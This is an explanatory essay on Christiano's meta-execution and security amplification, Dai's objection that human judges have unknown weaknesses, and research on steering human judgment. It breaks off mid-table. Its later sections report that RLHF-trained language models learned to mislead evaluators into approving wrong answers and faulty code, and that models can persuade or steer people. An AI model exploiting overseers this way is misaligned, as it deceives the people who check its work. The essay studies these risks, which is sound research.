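# Meta-execution and the reliability of humans as judges of arguments

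## Where the question comes from and the basic terms

Meta-execution is a procedure for making decisions in which many people, or many copies of one person, each see only a small piece of the problem. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), proposed it in 2016. He hoped it would help people assess material that a reader could not safely judge alone, such as a long argument from a system cleverer than the reader. Wei Dai, who has disputed Christiano's approach with him at length, doubted that any instructions could make people safe judges of such material, because people have undiscovered weaknesses and the instructions must be written in ordinary, imprecise language.

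Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then worked at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Dai is a computer engineer. According to Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he has worked on cryptography, cryptocurrency, decision theory and metaphilosophy, which is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right. Both men borrow their terms for human error from computer security, where engineers expect any complicated system to contain flaws that an attacker can find before its builders do.

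### Why human approval is a risky target

Christiano described the practical problem in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#44*. An AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that its human readers cannot follow. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can reject whatever they do not understand and permanently give up a large range of things the system could have done for them. The accelerator can at least be switched on once it is built. An argument about how to govern a country, or about what is worth wanting, may never be tested that clearly, so readers would have to rely almost entirely on their own judgment of the argument.

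Training can make this worse. In one common method, people rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model towards outputs that get higher ratings. The *overseer* is the person whose judgment the system learns to follow or satisfy, or a model that stands in for that person. Ratings reflect quality only where the overseer judges well, and a strong search for high ratings will find outputs that she rates too highly.

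A toy calculation gives a sense of how fast this happens. Suppose an overseer misjudges one argument in a hundred, and suppose the misjudged ones are bad arguments that she rates above every sound one. A system that shows her a single argument at random fools her one time in a hundred. A system that drafts a thousand and submits the one she would rate highest fools her almost every time, because the chance that a thousand drafts include no such argument is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The system needs no intention to deceive for this to happen. It only has to search hard for what she approves of. (Real overseers are surely not so uniform, and their worst errors need not be the ones they rate highest. The calculation shows the direction of the pressure and says little about its size.)

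Training a model to imitate the overseer, without any ratings, does not avoid the problem. If some input makes her act badly, a competent imitator will act badly on it too. Christiano's list of such inputs included trickery, threats, bugs in the interface through which people give their judgments, and science-fiction messages that break a mind just by reaching it. Dai calls weaknesses of this kind *security holes*. The person fails on the input consistently, so copies of her fail on it too, and taking a vote among them does not help. Adding a few readers and taking a vote does usually correct lapses of attention, such as mistakes an overseer makes because she is tired.

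### One hard question and three copies

An example will help explain the remaining terms. An official named Ana has to decide whether her city should replace its water pipes this year. She can't work it all out in an afternoon, but suppose she can make three copies of herself and give each one a question: how likely are the pipes to fail in the next ten years, what would replacement cost, and what else could the city do with the money? She reads their short answers and combines them into one.

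Each copy is a *worker*, meaning any person, copy or model that handles a single piece of a divided task. Together they form an *amplification* of Ana, a combination of many workers that is more capable or more dependable than one of them. The copies can delegate too. The copy with the question about pipe failure can ask further copies about the age of the pipes, the soil and the record of past leaks, and those copies can delegate in turn. Christiano calls the idealised version of this tree *HCH*, a deliberately circular abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies who can themselves call on the same help.

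As a practical way to answer questions HCH is hopeless. If every worker asks three sub-questions and the tree runs ten levels below Ana, the bottom level alone holds 3¹⁰, or 59,049, workers. *Distillation* is the proposed remedy. Engineers train one fast model to imitate the slow group, or to earn its approval, and then use that model wherever they would have used the group. The two steps alternate. With A₀ for the first model, trained on Ana herself, each later model comes from the one before it by the rule

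Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Aₙ)).

In each round, Ana or a model of her works with several copies of the latest model, and the engineers compress the result into the next one. If all goes well, a model from the tenth round answers roughly as a deep tree would, using only the compute needed to run one model. But distillation needs an overseer who can tell whether the new model is really doing what the group does, which is itself a hard problem. Christiano also said explicitly that the learning process may add weaknesses no human ever had, and his proposal covered only the weaknesses that come from the people.

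Delegation by itself does not remove those either. Suppose a contractor gives Ana a report that contains a fallacy she would fall for. If she passes the report to a copy of herself and asks whether it is sound, the copy will fall for the fallacy too, and Ana will have a second opinion in the report's favour. Any gain in safety has to come from how the workers divide the report and what each of them sees.

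### The proposal of 2016

Christiano published his account of this problem on 26 October 2016, calling it *security amplification*. The task is to take a decision-maker with unknown security holes and build from it a group for which harmful inputs are harder to find. He preferred to measure security by the difficulty of finding them rather than by their share of all possible inputs, because in practice nobody will encounter an input that would take an attacker exponentially long to find. If each round of amplification multiplied the difficulty, and distillation limited the computation needed between rounds, the human weaknesses would shrink away over successive rounds without the models having to become more capable.

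Meta-execution was his candidate for the amplification step. Its workers decide what should happen next in a computation, and they handle most of the input through labels that stand for text they have not read. He proposed it as a way to improve capability and security together. He wrote that the largest uncertainty was whether the procedure could work at all while preserving the workers' good intentions. Even if it did work, he expected it to be hard to tell whether it made anyone more secure.

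In 2012 Christiano imagined a person thinking in a comfortable simulated environment, with an AI system acting on whatever conclusions that person would reach. Dai thought that by the time of meta-execution, Christiano's schemes placed people in a far more hostile environment, where they worked under time pressure on messages that a superintelligent opponent might have written. Dai had doubts even about the comfortable version. He observed that people's views tend to diverge when they cannot check their ideas by experiment or proof, as happens in politics and religion.

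### Dai's comment

The sharpest statement of this dispute is a comment on a forum post that asked where the first benign agent was supposed to come from. Christiano used "benign" to mean, roughly, that an agent tries to reason as its user would want. Repeated amplification has to start from a benign agent, and an ordinary person exposed to hostile messages may not be one.

Dai was answering another participant there, not Christiano. This participant thought that critics had given up too early on positive arguments for the safety of such schemes, and did not want to settle for "I ran out of ideas for how to break it". The participant sketched an argument by induction about a system made of many short-lived copies of one person, called Som in the discussion. The argument assumes that almost no single page of text that the world would naturally supply can corrupt Som's values within an hour.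 It would then show that copies who receive harmless pages pass on harmless pages, so the whole system stays sound however long it runs.

Dai granted that something like this might work if the builders faced no pressure from rivals and could accept great inefficiency, but he raised three difficulties. First, he argued that a model of Som and some fairly crude optimisation might be enough to produce a corrupting page, without a superhuman author. Second, the copies have to share information to match what one person could think through in days or years, so a copy who has a mistaken philosophical epiphany can pass it on. Averaging over many runs would remove epiphanies that struck by chance, but not errors to which Som is prone by temperament or because of his strange situation. Third, the system's answers go out into the world and shape the questions that come back. Someone could ask it a series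 of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to build the corrupting page that the argument assumed would never turn up. The other participant called this last point the biggest objection to the structure of the argument.

Dai concluded that nobody could argue rigorously about such a system without a deep understanding of philosophical reasoning. The other participant then asked him which AI design could best use that understanding if people ever reached it. Dai could think of two forms the understanding might take, and found neither very plausible.

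It might take the form of instructions that let people, or models of people, process philosophical arguments safely and correctly, together with a justification of those instructions. Dai compared this to a detailed design for meta-execution with theory and evidence for why it works. He was doubtful because natural language is "fuzzy and imprecise" and humans are "full of unknown security holes". He could not see how instructions would make such readers safe, or what information could make anyone confident that the instructions had worked.

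The result might instead be algorithms that reason about philosophical problems in a formal language, with further algorithms to translate ordinary arguments into that language and a justification for both. A formal language would remove much of the vagueness and take human readers out of the reasoning. Dai objected that such a result was very far from anything people knew and fitted none of the current trends in AI design, among which he counted deep learning and Christiano's own schemes. In a later edit, he allowed that researchers might get there if they had a lot of time without the pressure of an arms race. Otherwise, he thought, success would depend on some future insight he could not foresee.

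Dai doubted a general kind of solution and named meta-execution as the nearest existing example. He did not go through Christiano's procedure to find the step that fails. His sentence about instructions also contains two complaints that need different evidence. The first is about whether people following a given procedure can still be fooled, which experiments can partly settle. The second is about what would justify trusting the procedure on arguments that nobody has seen yet. This is harder to settle, and a good experimental record would answer it only in part.

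### What became of the idea

Others pressed Christiano on similar points. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a critique from 2017 at the latest, objected that his larger training scheme rested on plausibility arguments, such as that amplification plausibly works and that an overseer can plausibly keep watch on a trained model. It argued that such beliefs are hard to act on because they seldom come with a strong model that implies the claim is probably true. Christiano replied in the comments that he did not expect a formal proof, but was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence. He also agreed that nobody could be confident in any alignment scheme without a better understanding of deliberation, though he hoped to work out exactly which parts of it one needs to understand and leave the rest alone. This was a real concession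 to Dai's side, and it left the two disagreeing mainly about how much understanding is enough.

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 account saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own.

By then researchers had taken up related ideas under other names. The research organisation Ought studied *factored cognition*, which means solving a mental task through small sub-tasks, each done by someone who lacks the context of the whole, and tried it with human participants. In 2018 Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them. Both methods are meant to let a person reach a sound verdict on something too large to inspect. Factored cognition drops most of the system of labels and unread messages.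 In debate, the job of finding the weak point in an argument goes to an opponent with a reason to look for it.

The terms "security amplification" and "meta-execution" later became rare. A commenter on Christiano's account searched LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, and found only one passing reference to either term in the preceding three years. The commenter asked whether people had stopped thinking the problem was important or had run out of ideas. One reader answered that the two approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

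## When an argument has been handled correctly

Dai wanted instructions that would let people process philosophical arguments "safely and correctly". "Correctly" could mean at least four things: that a person reaches true conclusions, takes only valid steps, gives the same verdict whenever she sees the same argument, or resists an opponent who tries to talk her into error. Sensible people tend to do all four, but a person can do any one of them without the other three. Suppose Ana, the official deciding about her city's water pipes, has four advisers.

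An old engineer knows the network so well that he is nearly always right about which pipes will burst, but he can't explain how he knows. Depending on his mood, he calls a consultant's report sound on Monday and muddled on Friday, without changing his mind about the pipes. Anyone could mislead him by slipping him false records of past leaks.

A logic student might never take an invalid step but still accept whatever premises sound plausible to her at the time. If someone tells her that all pipes laid before 1950 are lead and that the pipe in Mill Street was laid in 1940, she will validly conclude that it is lead, which may be false. An opponent can therefore lead her to a false conclusion just by choosing the premises she is given.

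A clerk approves every report longer than fifty pages and rejects the rest. He gives the same report the same verdict every time, and contractors soon learn to write long reports.

The last adviser reads nothing and decides by tossing a coin, so no opponent can mislead him, but he is wrong half the time.

Ana needs some combination of these virtues. Christiano came close to describing it in his scheme's starting assumption about a competent person, which is that her beliefs reliably get more accurate when she hears arguments made by other humans. This works as a definition of reliability if it always specifies the source of the arguments. A person can be reliable about arguments from her colleagues but unreliable about arguments that a much more capable system has selected because they persuade her.

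Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran into the same issue when they tried to state reliability as a number. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that a human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution. It points out that this distribution could be the questions people normally receive or the very different set that trained AI debaters end up putting to the judge. Suppose the judge is wrong about a thousand of a million possible questions, so that ε is one in a thousand. If the debaters steer every exchange towards those thousand, she is wrong every time, even though her error rate across the full million is still one in a thousand.

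### Security holes and other mistakes

A security hole defeats a person and her copies alike. People make other kinds of mistake as well, and those have easier remedies.

A majority vote among copies of a judge makes random errors less likely. Suppose Ana misreads any given table one time in a hundred. If three copies of her vote, the result is wrong only if at least two of them err. If each copy errs independently with probability p, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 10,000 here. (Christiano calls this reliability amplification, using "reliability" in the narrower sense of freedom from random failures.) But if a particular misleading chart fools Ana nine times in ten, then by the same formula voting raises the chance of error from 90% to 97%.

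People can correct for a consistent bias once somebody has found it. If Ana knows that she underestimates building costs, she can scale her estimates up, and written instructions can remind her to do it. But nobody can write a specific instruction against a weakness that nobody has noticed, which is why it matters that the security holes in Dai's complaint are unknown. Christiano accepted this difficulty and wanted a procedure that would work without anyone having to discover the holes first.

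Ignorance is different again. If Ana has never learned how old the pipes are, she may guess wrongly, but she can also say that she doesn't know, and the missing date will put her right. A security hole can remain when she has every fact she needs. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, describe experiments in which psychologists gave people figures like these about a medical treatment:

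| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

In both groups exactly seven in eight recovered, so the figures give no reason to think that the treatment works. Many people concluded that it does, because so many of the treated patients recovered. Someone could sell them a useless treatment without lying or hiding anything. Psychologists have documented this error, so a reader who has studied it can treat it as a known bias, but it remains a security hole in everyone else's judgment.

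### Unreasonably compelling arguments

In his 2016 account, Christiano discussed a phrase that disables its reader and a question that triggers a faulty intuition, but the attack closest to Dai's worry was what Christiano called an *unreasonably compelling argument*. Such an argument would convince people without giving them a good reason to change their minds. At the extreme, someone with a supply of these arguments could persuade people of nearly any position. Christiano did not claim to have one, but he worried that minds more powerful than ours might produce them.

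To explain what makes an argument unreasonable, Christiano began with a case where nothing goes wrong. Suppose Ana learns today that tomorrow she will hear an argument from a particular source, evaluate it correctly with that source in mind, and come to believe that the city should replace its pipes. Christiano thought that she should accept the conclusion now. Philosophers have a similar idea, the reflection principle. Spohn (2023) cites a version that Binkley published in 1968, which says that if you now believe that you will believe something tomorrow, you should believe it already. Christiano's version is much safer because it requires the evaluation to be correct. Without that condition, someone who expected a cult to brainwash her would have to adopt its beliefs beforehand.

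He bases his test for a correct evaluation on this. An evaluation seems wrong if Ana, fully understanding how it went, would not think the argument should have persuaded her. This might be called the *endorsement test*.

Ana reads two reports in favour of replacing the pipes. In the first, the city's engineers use records from every comparable city that keeps them to estimate that there would be 300 bursts over the next ten years with the old pipes and 50 with new ones. A burst costs about €40,000, so new pipes would save about €10 million (250 × €40,000), and they would cost €7 million to lay. Ana agrees, then looks back at how she was persuaded. She checked the source of the burst figures and the multiplication, and compared the saving with the cost. She is content to have been persuaded this way.

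In the second report, the contractor who would do the work describes ten burst mains in ten cities, includes photographs of flooded nurseries, and says the offer lapses at midnight. Ana agrees with this report too. Looking back, she realizes she thought bursts were common because she had just read about ten of them, and she didn't look any further because of the deadline. She now thinks the report shouldn't have persuaded her. The contractor picked the cases from thousands of cities, and he could have found ten burst mains whether they were common or rare, so she can learn almost nothing from his examples about how often pipes burst.

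Both reports lead her to the same conclusion, which may well be true. But the contractor could have argued just as persuasively for keeping the old pipes, using ten towns that regretted replacing theirs and some photographs of closed libraries. The engineers, using their method, could have reached the opposite conclusion only if the records had been different.

### Arguments that survive every review

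Reviewing an evaluation also requires judgment, and a clever opponent can prepare for it. Christiano considered a person who finds an argument convincing, rewrites her evaluation as a series of steps such as "I concluded x from a and b", and still finds it convincing. If the argument is bad, he thought, either the trick lies inside a single step or she has misjudged whether the steps together give a good reason to believe the conclusion. In the first case, another round of the procedure can break that step into parts and examine them. In the second, she could review her review, but the opponent might have planned for that too.

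An argument is a *fixed point* if it convinces Ana and its evaluation convinces her again at every further level of review, so that more review doesn't change the verdict. If bad fixed points exist, they limit how far security amplification can go. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find an argument that fools Ana alone, each round of amplification doubles that time, and a bad fixed point takes 1,000 days to find. After ten rounds the ordinary attack takes 1,024 days, so looking for the fixed point is faster and further rounds add no security.

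Christiano was unsure whether to count this as an attack. He granted that a plainly wrong argument might have the property, but he found it very hard to construct a plausible example. If Ana would still approve of her reasons however closely she looked at them, then perhaps the argument convinces her for reasons she endorses, and it is unclear what calling it unreasonable would mean. He thought the plan was much more likely to fail earlier, because people would be unable to evaluate arguments in this abstract way.

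A respectable philosophical tradition supports Christiano's view. In Stich and Nisbett's account, Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of reasoning and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other. They drop a rule if it yields an inference they won't accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. Goodman held that the resulting agreement is all the justification either can have. John Rawls later called this state *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the best equilibrium as one whose parts a person has no inclination to revise further, which is close to Christiano's fixed point.

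Stich and Nisbett thought that Goodman was wrong, because bad rules can pass his test. Their first example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to turn up. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed it in his textbook *Elements of Logic*. He wrote that if a face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chance of coming up grows until it is nearly certain. Suppose Coppée watches forty throws without a six and then bets on one, though the chance is still one in six. When he reviews his decision, he finds that he expected a six because none had come up for so long, and he approves because this is the rule he teaches. When he reviews the review, he finds the same rule and approves again.

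Coppée looks like the example that Christiano had trouble constructing, but the wider evidence is less clear. Stich and Nisbett admitted that some of their cases rest on anecdote and conjecture, and that psychologists had stronger evidence that people use bad rules than that they endorse those rules on reflection.

A defender of Goodman can reply that Coppée had not reflected enough. Someone could point out to him that his rule conflicts with his other beliefs, for instance that a die carries no trace of its earlier throws, and he might then drop it. Stich and Nisbett discuss this reply and concede that one can often teach reasonable people to give up such rules.

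The reply raises the question of what "fully understanding" an evaluation involves in Christiano's test. If Ana only has to know which steps she took, she can carry out the test, but Coppée passes when he should fail. If she has to know everything that bears on whether those steps were any good, Coppée fails, but nobody can carry out the test, because it would require knowing about one's own undiscovered weaknesses. Any usable version falls between these, and how well it works depends on whether somebody brings up the awkward fact, which the opponent who wrote the argument has no reason to do.

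Philosophers who study *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well one's own thinking is working, have asked what a person may conclude from checking herself. The central example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning while she feels perfectly clear-headed. Pilots at that height get such calculations right only half the time. It would be absurd for her to argue that the thin air can't have affected her because her calculation supports her answer. Some philosophers conclude that she must set the doubtful reasoning aside when she decides how far to trust it, a requirement they call Independence.

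By that standard, repeated self-review may be worth very little. Suppose half the arguments Ana receives from some source are bad, and good arguments always pass her review. If each review independently has a half chance of catching a bad argument, only one bad argument in 1,024 gets through ten reviews, and Ana can be almost certain that the arguments left are good. If the bad arguments exploit a weakness present in every review, they all get through, and she should be as unsure after ten reviews as she was at the start. Ana sees the same ten approvals for each surviving argument in both cases.

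Other philosophers think that Aisha should go on believing she has enough fuel, because the oxygen level has no bearing on what is in the tank and her instruments still support her answer. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio adds that if every rule of reasoning should be set aside when one doubts one is applying it well, then so should the rule for handling doubts. Each rule for handling doubts would then need another, and the series would either continue forever or stop at a rule that no doubt can overturn. People who reason well also tend to end up with less accurate beliefs when they defer to doubts about themselves than when they ignore them.

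These points help Christiano to some extent. Every procedure for evaluating arguments ends in judgments that somebody simply makes, and the bare possibility of a hidden weakness counts equally against all of them, including the judgment that an argument is unsafe. But Aisha has more than that possibility to go on, because she has an altimeter reading and a failure rate. Ana similarly has a specific reason for doubt if she knows that an argument comes from a system that searched for whatever would persuade her, and she can't remove that doubt by consulting the same judgment again.

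### Questions without an answer key

Something other than the reasoner's own approval can expose each of these errors. Coppée would lose money at dice, and the recovery rate among untreated patients shows that the treatment did nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, a witness who saw a murder at close range is sure he can identify the killer. Then he reads research showing that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. He could hardly have learned this by examining his memory, and researchers can establish it only where they have another way to find out who was there.

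*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) sorts research tasks by whether such checks exist. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack them, though people can still be good at them. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if it is hard to specify how. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. They could correct the mistake because hypotheses in physics are fairly easy to test. The paper is about AI safety research, where a mistake might be discovered only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Its description of the worrying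 tasks fits moral and philosophical arguments at least as well.

Suppose a system argues to Ana that it makes no moral difference how far away a person lives, and that distance in time is no different in kind from distance in space, so the city should care as much about a resident five hundred years from now as about one alive today. Serious people disagree about both premises. If the argument persuades Ana, it is hard to say whether she has learned something or been manipulated, and she can't find out by checking a prediction. The argument may also change the moral judgments she would later use to review it, so she might approve of it a year later in either case.

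This makes it hard even to measure how reliable she is. There is no agreed list of moral truths to compare with her conclusions. A logician can confirm that her steps are valid, but people who disagree about ethics often disagree about the premises. She may be as consistent as the clerk with his fifty pages. Nobody can tell whether an opponent has talked her into a wrong conclusion without knowing which conclusions are wrong. A developed metaphilosophy might supply a standard, but nobody has one yet.

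A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* made this objection to ε, asking how an experiment could verify a human error rate on questions with no known true answers. One reply was that larger teams, more expertise and more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers. In ethics this helps only if longer deliberation brings people closer to being right, and Dai had observed that people's views tend to diverge where they cannot test them.

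The institute's researchers also offer a criterion that does not depend on the judge approving of her own reasoning. In their version of debate, one AI system defends a claim, and its critic may rewrite the human judge's answers on any small fraction ε of questions. With ideal debaters, the defender can win only if it has an argument that survives any such rewriting. Such an argument stays good even if the judge has some security holes in unknown places. But the same commenter suspected that, for a narrow question, the critic could rewrite all the human answers that matter without exceeding that fraction. Moral arguments seem especially vulnerable to this, because many of them rest on two or three intuitions.

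Even random mistakes are harder to correct when a question has several defensible answers. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy of a person picks an answer at random. If the copies who chose good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%.

Moral philosophers rely on reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Its supporters usually present it as an account of when a belief is justified, not when it is true. So by tolerating fixed points, Christiano holds Ana's moral beliefs to no higher a standard than many philosophers apply to their own. Stich and Nisbett wanted to repair Goodman's account by giving weight to the authority of experts. This works well enough for questions about dice, but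 in ethics people also disagree about who the experts are.

Rawls's full version of the method requires a person to consider every principle she might plausibly adopt, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments for it, which nobody can do. The view Ana settles on may depend on which arguments she hears and in what order, so a system that chooses them could influence her view even if each argument, on its own, passed every test she knew how to apply.

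## How vulnerable human judgment is to deliberate attack

The order in which people meet moral questions changes their answers, and a career in philosophy does not seem to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave familiar moral puzzles to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying the order from person to person. Order affected all three groups' answers by about the same amount. Nobody was trying to mislead the participants, so the result is a rough baseline for how much judgment shifts without a deliberate attack.

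Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields, and gave each of them two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle most philosophers know well. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path. Half the participants saw a variant of Push called Drop, in which a trapdoor replaces the shove. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

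Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first, slightly on the good side of neutral, and 4.2 when they read it second, slightly on the bad side. The order also affected whether they judged the two acts morally alike, which is what the puzzle is about. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated their two cases alike went from 26% to 56%. Other philosophers shifted less, but the comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference may be due to chance.

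Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and would otherwise save nobody. When the options gave the number of people saved, 32% of philosophers preferred the gamble. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 79% did. (These figures include a similar case about a nuclear accident.)

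As a safeguard, the researchers told half the participants to reflect, to think of arguments on both sides and to consider other ways of describing each case, and then made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long and were just as susceptible. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects, or who claimed expertise on them, did no better, and neither did those who said they had held stable opinions beforehand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman said that this surprised them and that they were still inclined to think some level of expertise must protect people.

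The order hardly affected the rating of Push (5.5 when it came first, 5.2 when it came second), which participants condemned much more firmly than Switch. The 2012 experiment had also suggested that order could change which general principles philosophers endorse. The share who accepted that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect differed by 16 percentage points between the two orders, but the later study did not reproduce this effect.

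Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. Across all five, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The philosophers may have done better on one case, in which a man could save five swimmers from a shark but a fisherman would die. Whether the question was about the people saved or the person killed made a significant difference only to the laypeople. One of the researchers later acknowledged that this result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, and added that nobody can predict without testing which biases philosophers will escape. Ana's city could hire an ethicist to review arguments for her, but it would have to test the ethicist to learn which errors that person was immune to.

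### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Dilemmas like these have no agreed answer, so an experimenter can show that people are inconsistent but not which of their answers was the mistake. Judgments about arguments are sometimes easier to mark as right or wrong. Suppose someone argues that all the city's pipes have passed an inspection, that some pipes that have passed an inspection leak, and that therefore some of the city's pipes leak. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would prove that some whales have feathers, since all whales are animals and some animals have feathers. The pipe argument is still easy to accept, because old pipes do leak. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable *belief bias*.

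People's opinions can affect how they judge everyday arguments as well as textbook ones. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024), 249 UK residents judged 48 short arguments about the death penalty, compensation for phishing victims, and climate change. Half the arguments were strong by the standards of argumentation theory and half were weak, and participants agreed with some of the conclusions and disagreed with others. They made more mistakes when an argument's strength conflicted with their opinion of its conclusion.

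The study also recorded how long people took to answer and how much their mouse cursors wandered between the two answers, a sign of hesitation. In these conflicting cases, both measures were about the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so haste alone doesn't explain the mistakes. An overseer probably can't rely on a feeling of doubt to notice when she is making one.

The same paper reviews more encouraging findings. People with no training in argument analysis tend to rate arguments largely in line with specialists' principles. Without prompting, they often fail to check how a reason supports a claim, but they can do it when asked. This gives some hope that instructions can improve people's judgment.

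### Steering people with a model of them

An attacker would choose order and wording deliberately. Dai suggested that a model of a person and fairly crude optimisation might be enough to produce a page of text that corrupts that person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) also optimised against a model of human behaviour, but on a very small scale, using simple games and no text.

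They first trained a small neural network on records of 484 people playing one of these games, so that it could predict what a player would do next. Then they trained a second program to steer these simulated players over hundreds of thousands of games, which would have been impossible with real people. Finally, they tested the second program on 157 new human players.

Each player repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw whether the choice had earned a reward. Before every pick, the program decided which squares would pay, with the goal of making the player prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't just give the target square more rewards. People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In simulations, the program tended to assign the other square's rewards when the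 player was unlikely to pick it, and so unlikely to see them.

Two further games gave similar results. In the first, a test of attention, people had to press a key for most shapes and hold back for a few. A program that rearranged the sequence raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials, without any information about the person taking the test. In the second, players invested money with a partner who decided how much to return. A program trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first and then much less, and it made significantly more than a partner who chose at random. When the researchers rewarded the program for equal earnings, it steered people towards a fairer split.

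The stakes were tiny. Players received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each reward or unit of money they won in two of the games. They also had no arguments to evaluate, so the results provide little evidence about whether careful reading would have helped. The results do support Dai's claim about method, because the network that imitated people had at most ten internal units and still exposed weaknesses that real people shared.

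The attack was also weaker when the program was trained against a standard learning algorithm. That version steered simulated human players to its favoured square only 58% of the time. The original program steered them there 76% of the time, slightly more often than it did real players. The weaknesses were specific to human players, and the attacker needed data about humans to find them.

### Training on approval

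Training a model on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can apply a similar pressure even when nobody intends an attack. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two language models that were small for their time. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. In both tasks, the researchers knew the right answers without relying on the evaluators.

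Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so for the reading questions the researchers used automatic scorers trained on people's past judgments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. They then asked 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students experienced in programming to judge the models' work.

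After training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading questions and 14 on the programs. The outputs were barely more accurate than before. The clearest results concern wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scorer built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
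| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the scorer built for the reading task, evaluators' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time overall. They had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been more accurate. A majority vote among three evaluators judging independently would have raised the 65.1% to about 72%.

The decline wasn't due to lack of effort, since the people checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests evaluators thought to write. On the reading questions, the model had become better at presenting invented or selective evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often,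 which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the decline.

The same researchers also tried to catch the errors without relying on human readers. Other researchers had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly by examining the internal activity of the model that wrote them. A version of this detector worked on that sabotaged model but did little better than chance on the models trained for human approval. A defence that works well against a planted flaw may therefore fail against one that training produces unintentionally.

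The evaluators had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words, too little time to read it through, and ten minutes to check a program. The study did not vary their skill or give them much longer, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes a patient expert would have caught. But as the toy calculation about a thousand drafts predicted, training led the model to produce outputs that evaluators overrated, even though nobody had told it to look for them.

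### Conversations with persuasive systems

People are less guarded in ordinary conversation than evaluators, who know that their job is to find mistakes. Much stronger models have now argued with thousands of people in such conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

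Prizes gave the human persuaders a strong reason to try hard. The best could win up to £1,000, or £10 among the randomly chosen online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they picked the topics. The table gives the average movement towards the persuader's side, minus the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

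| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
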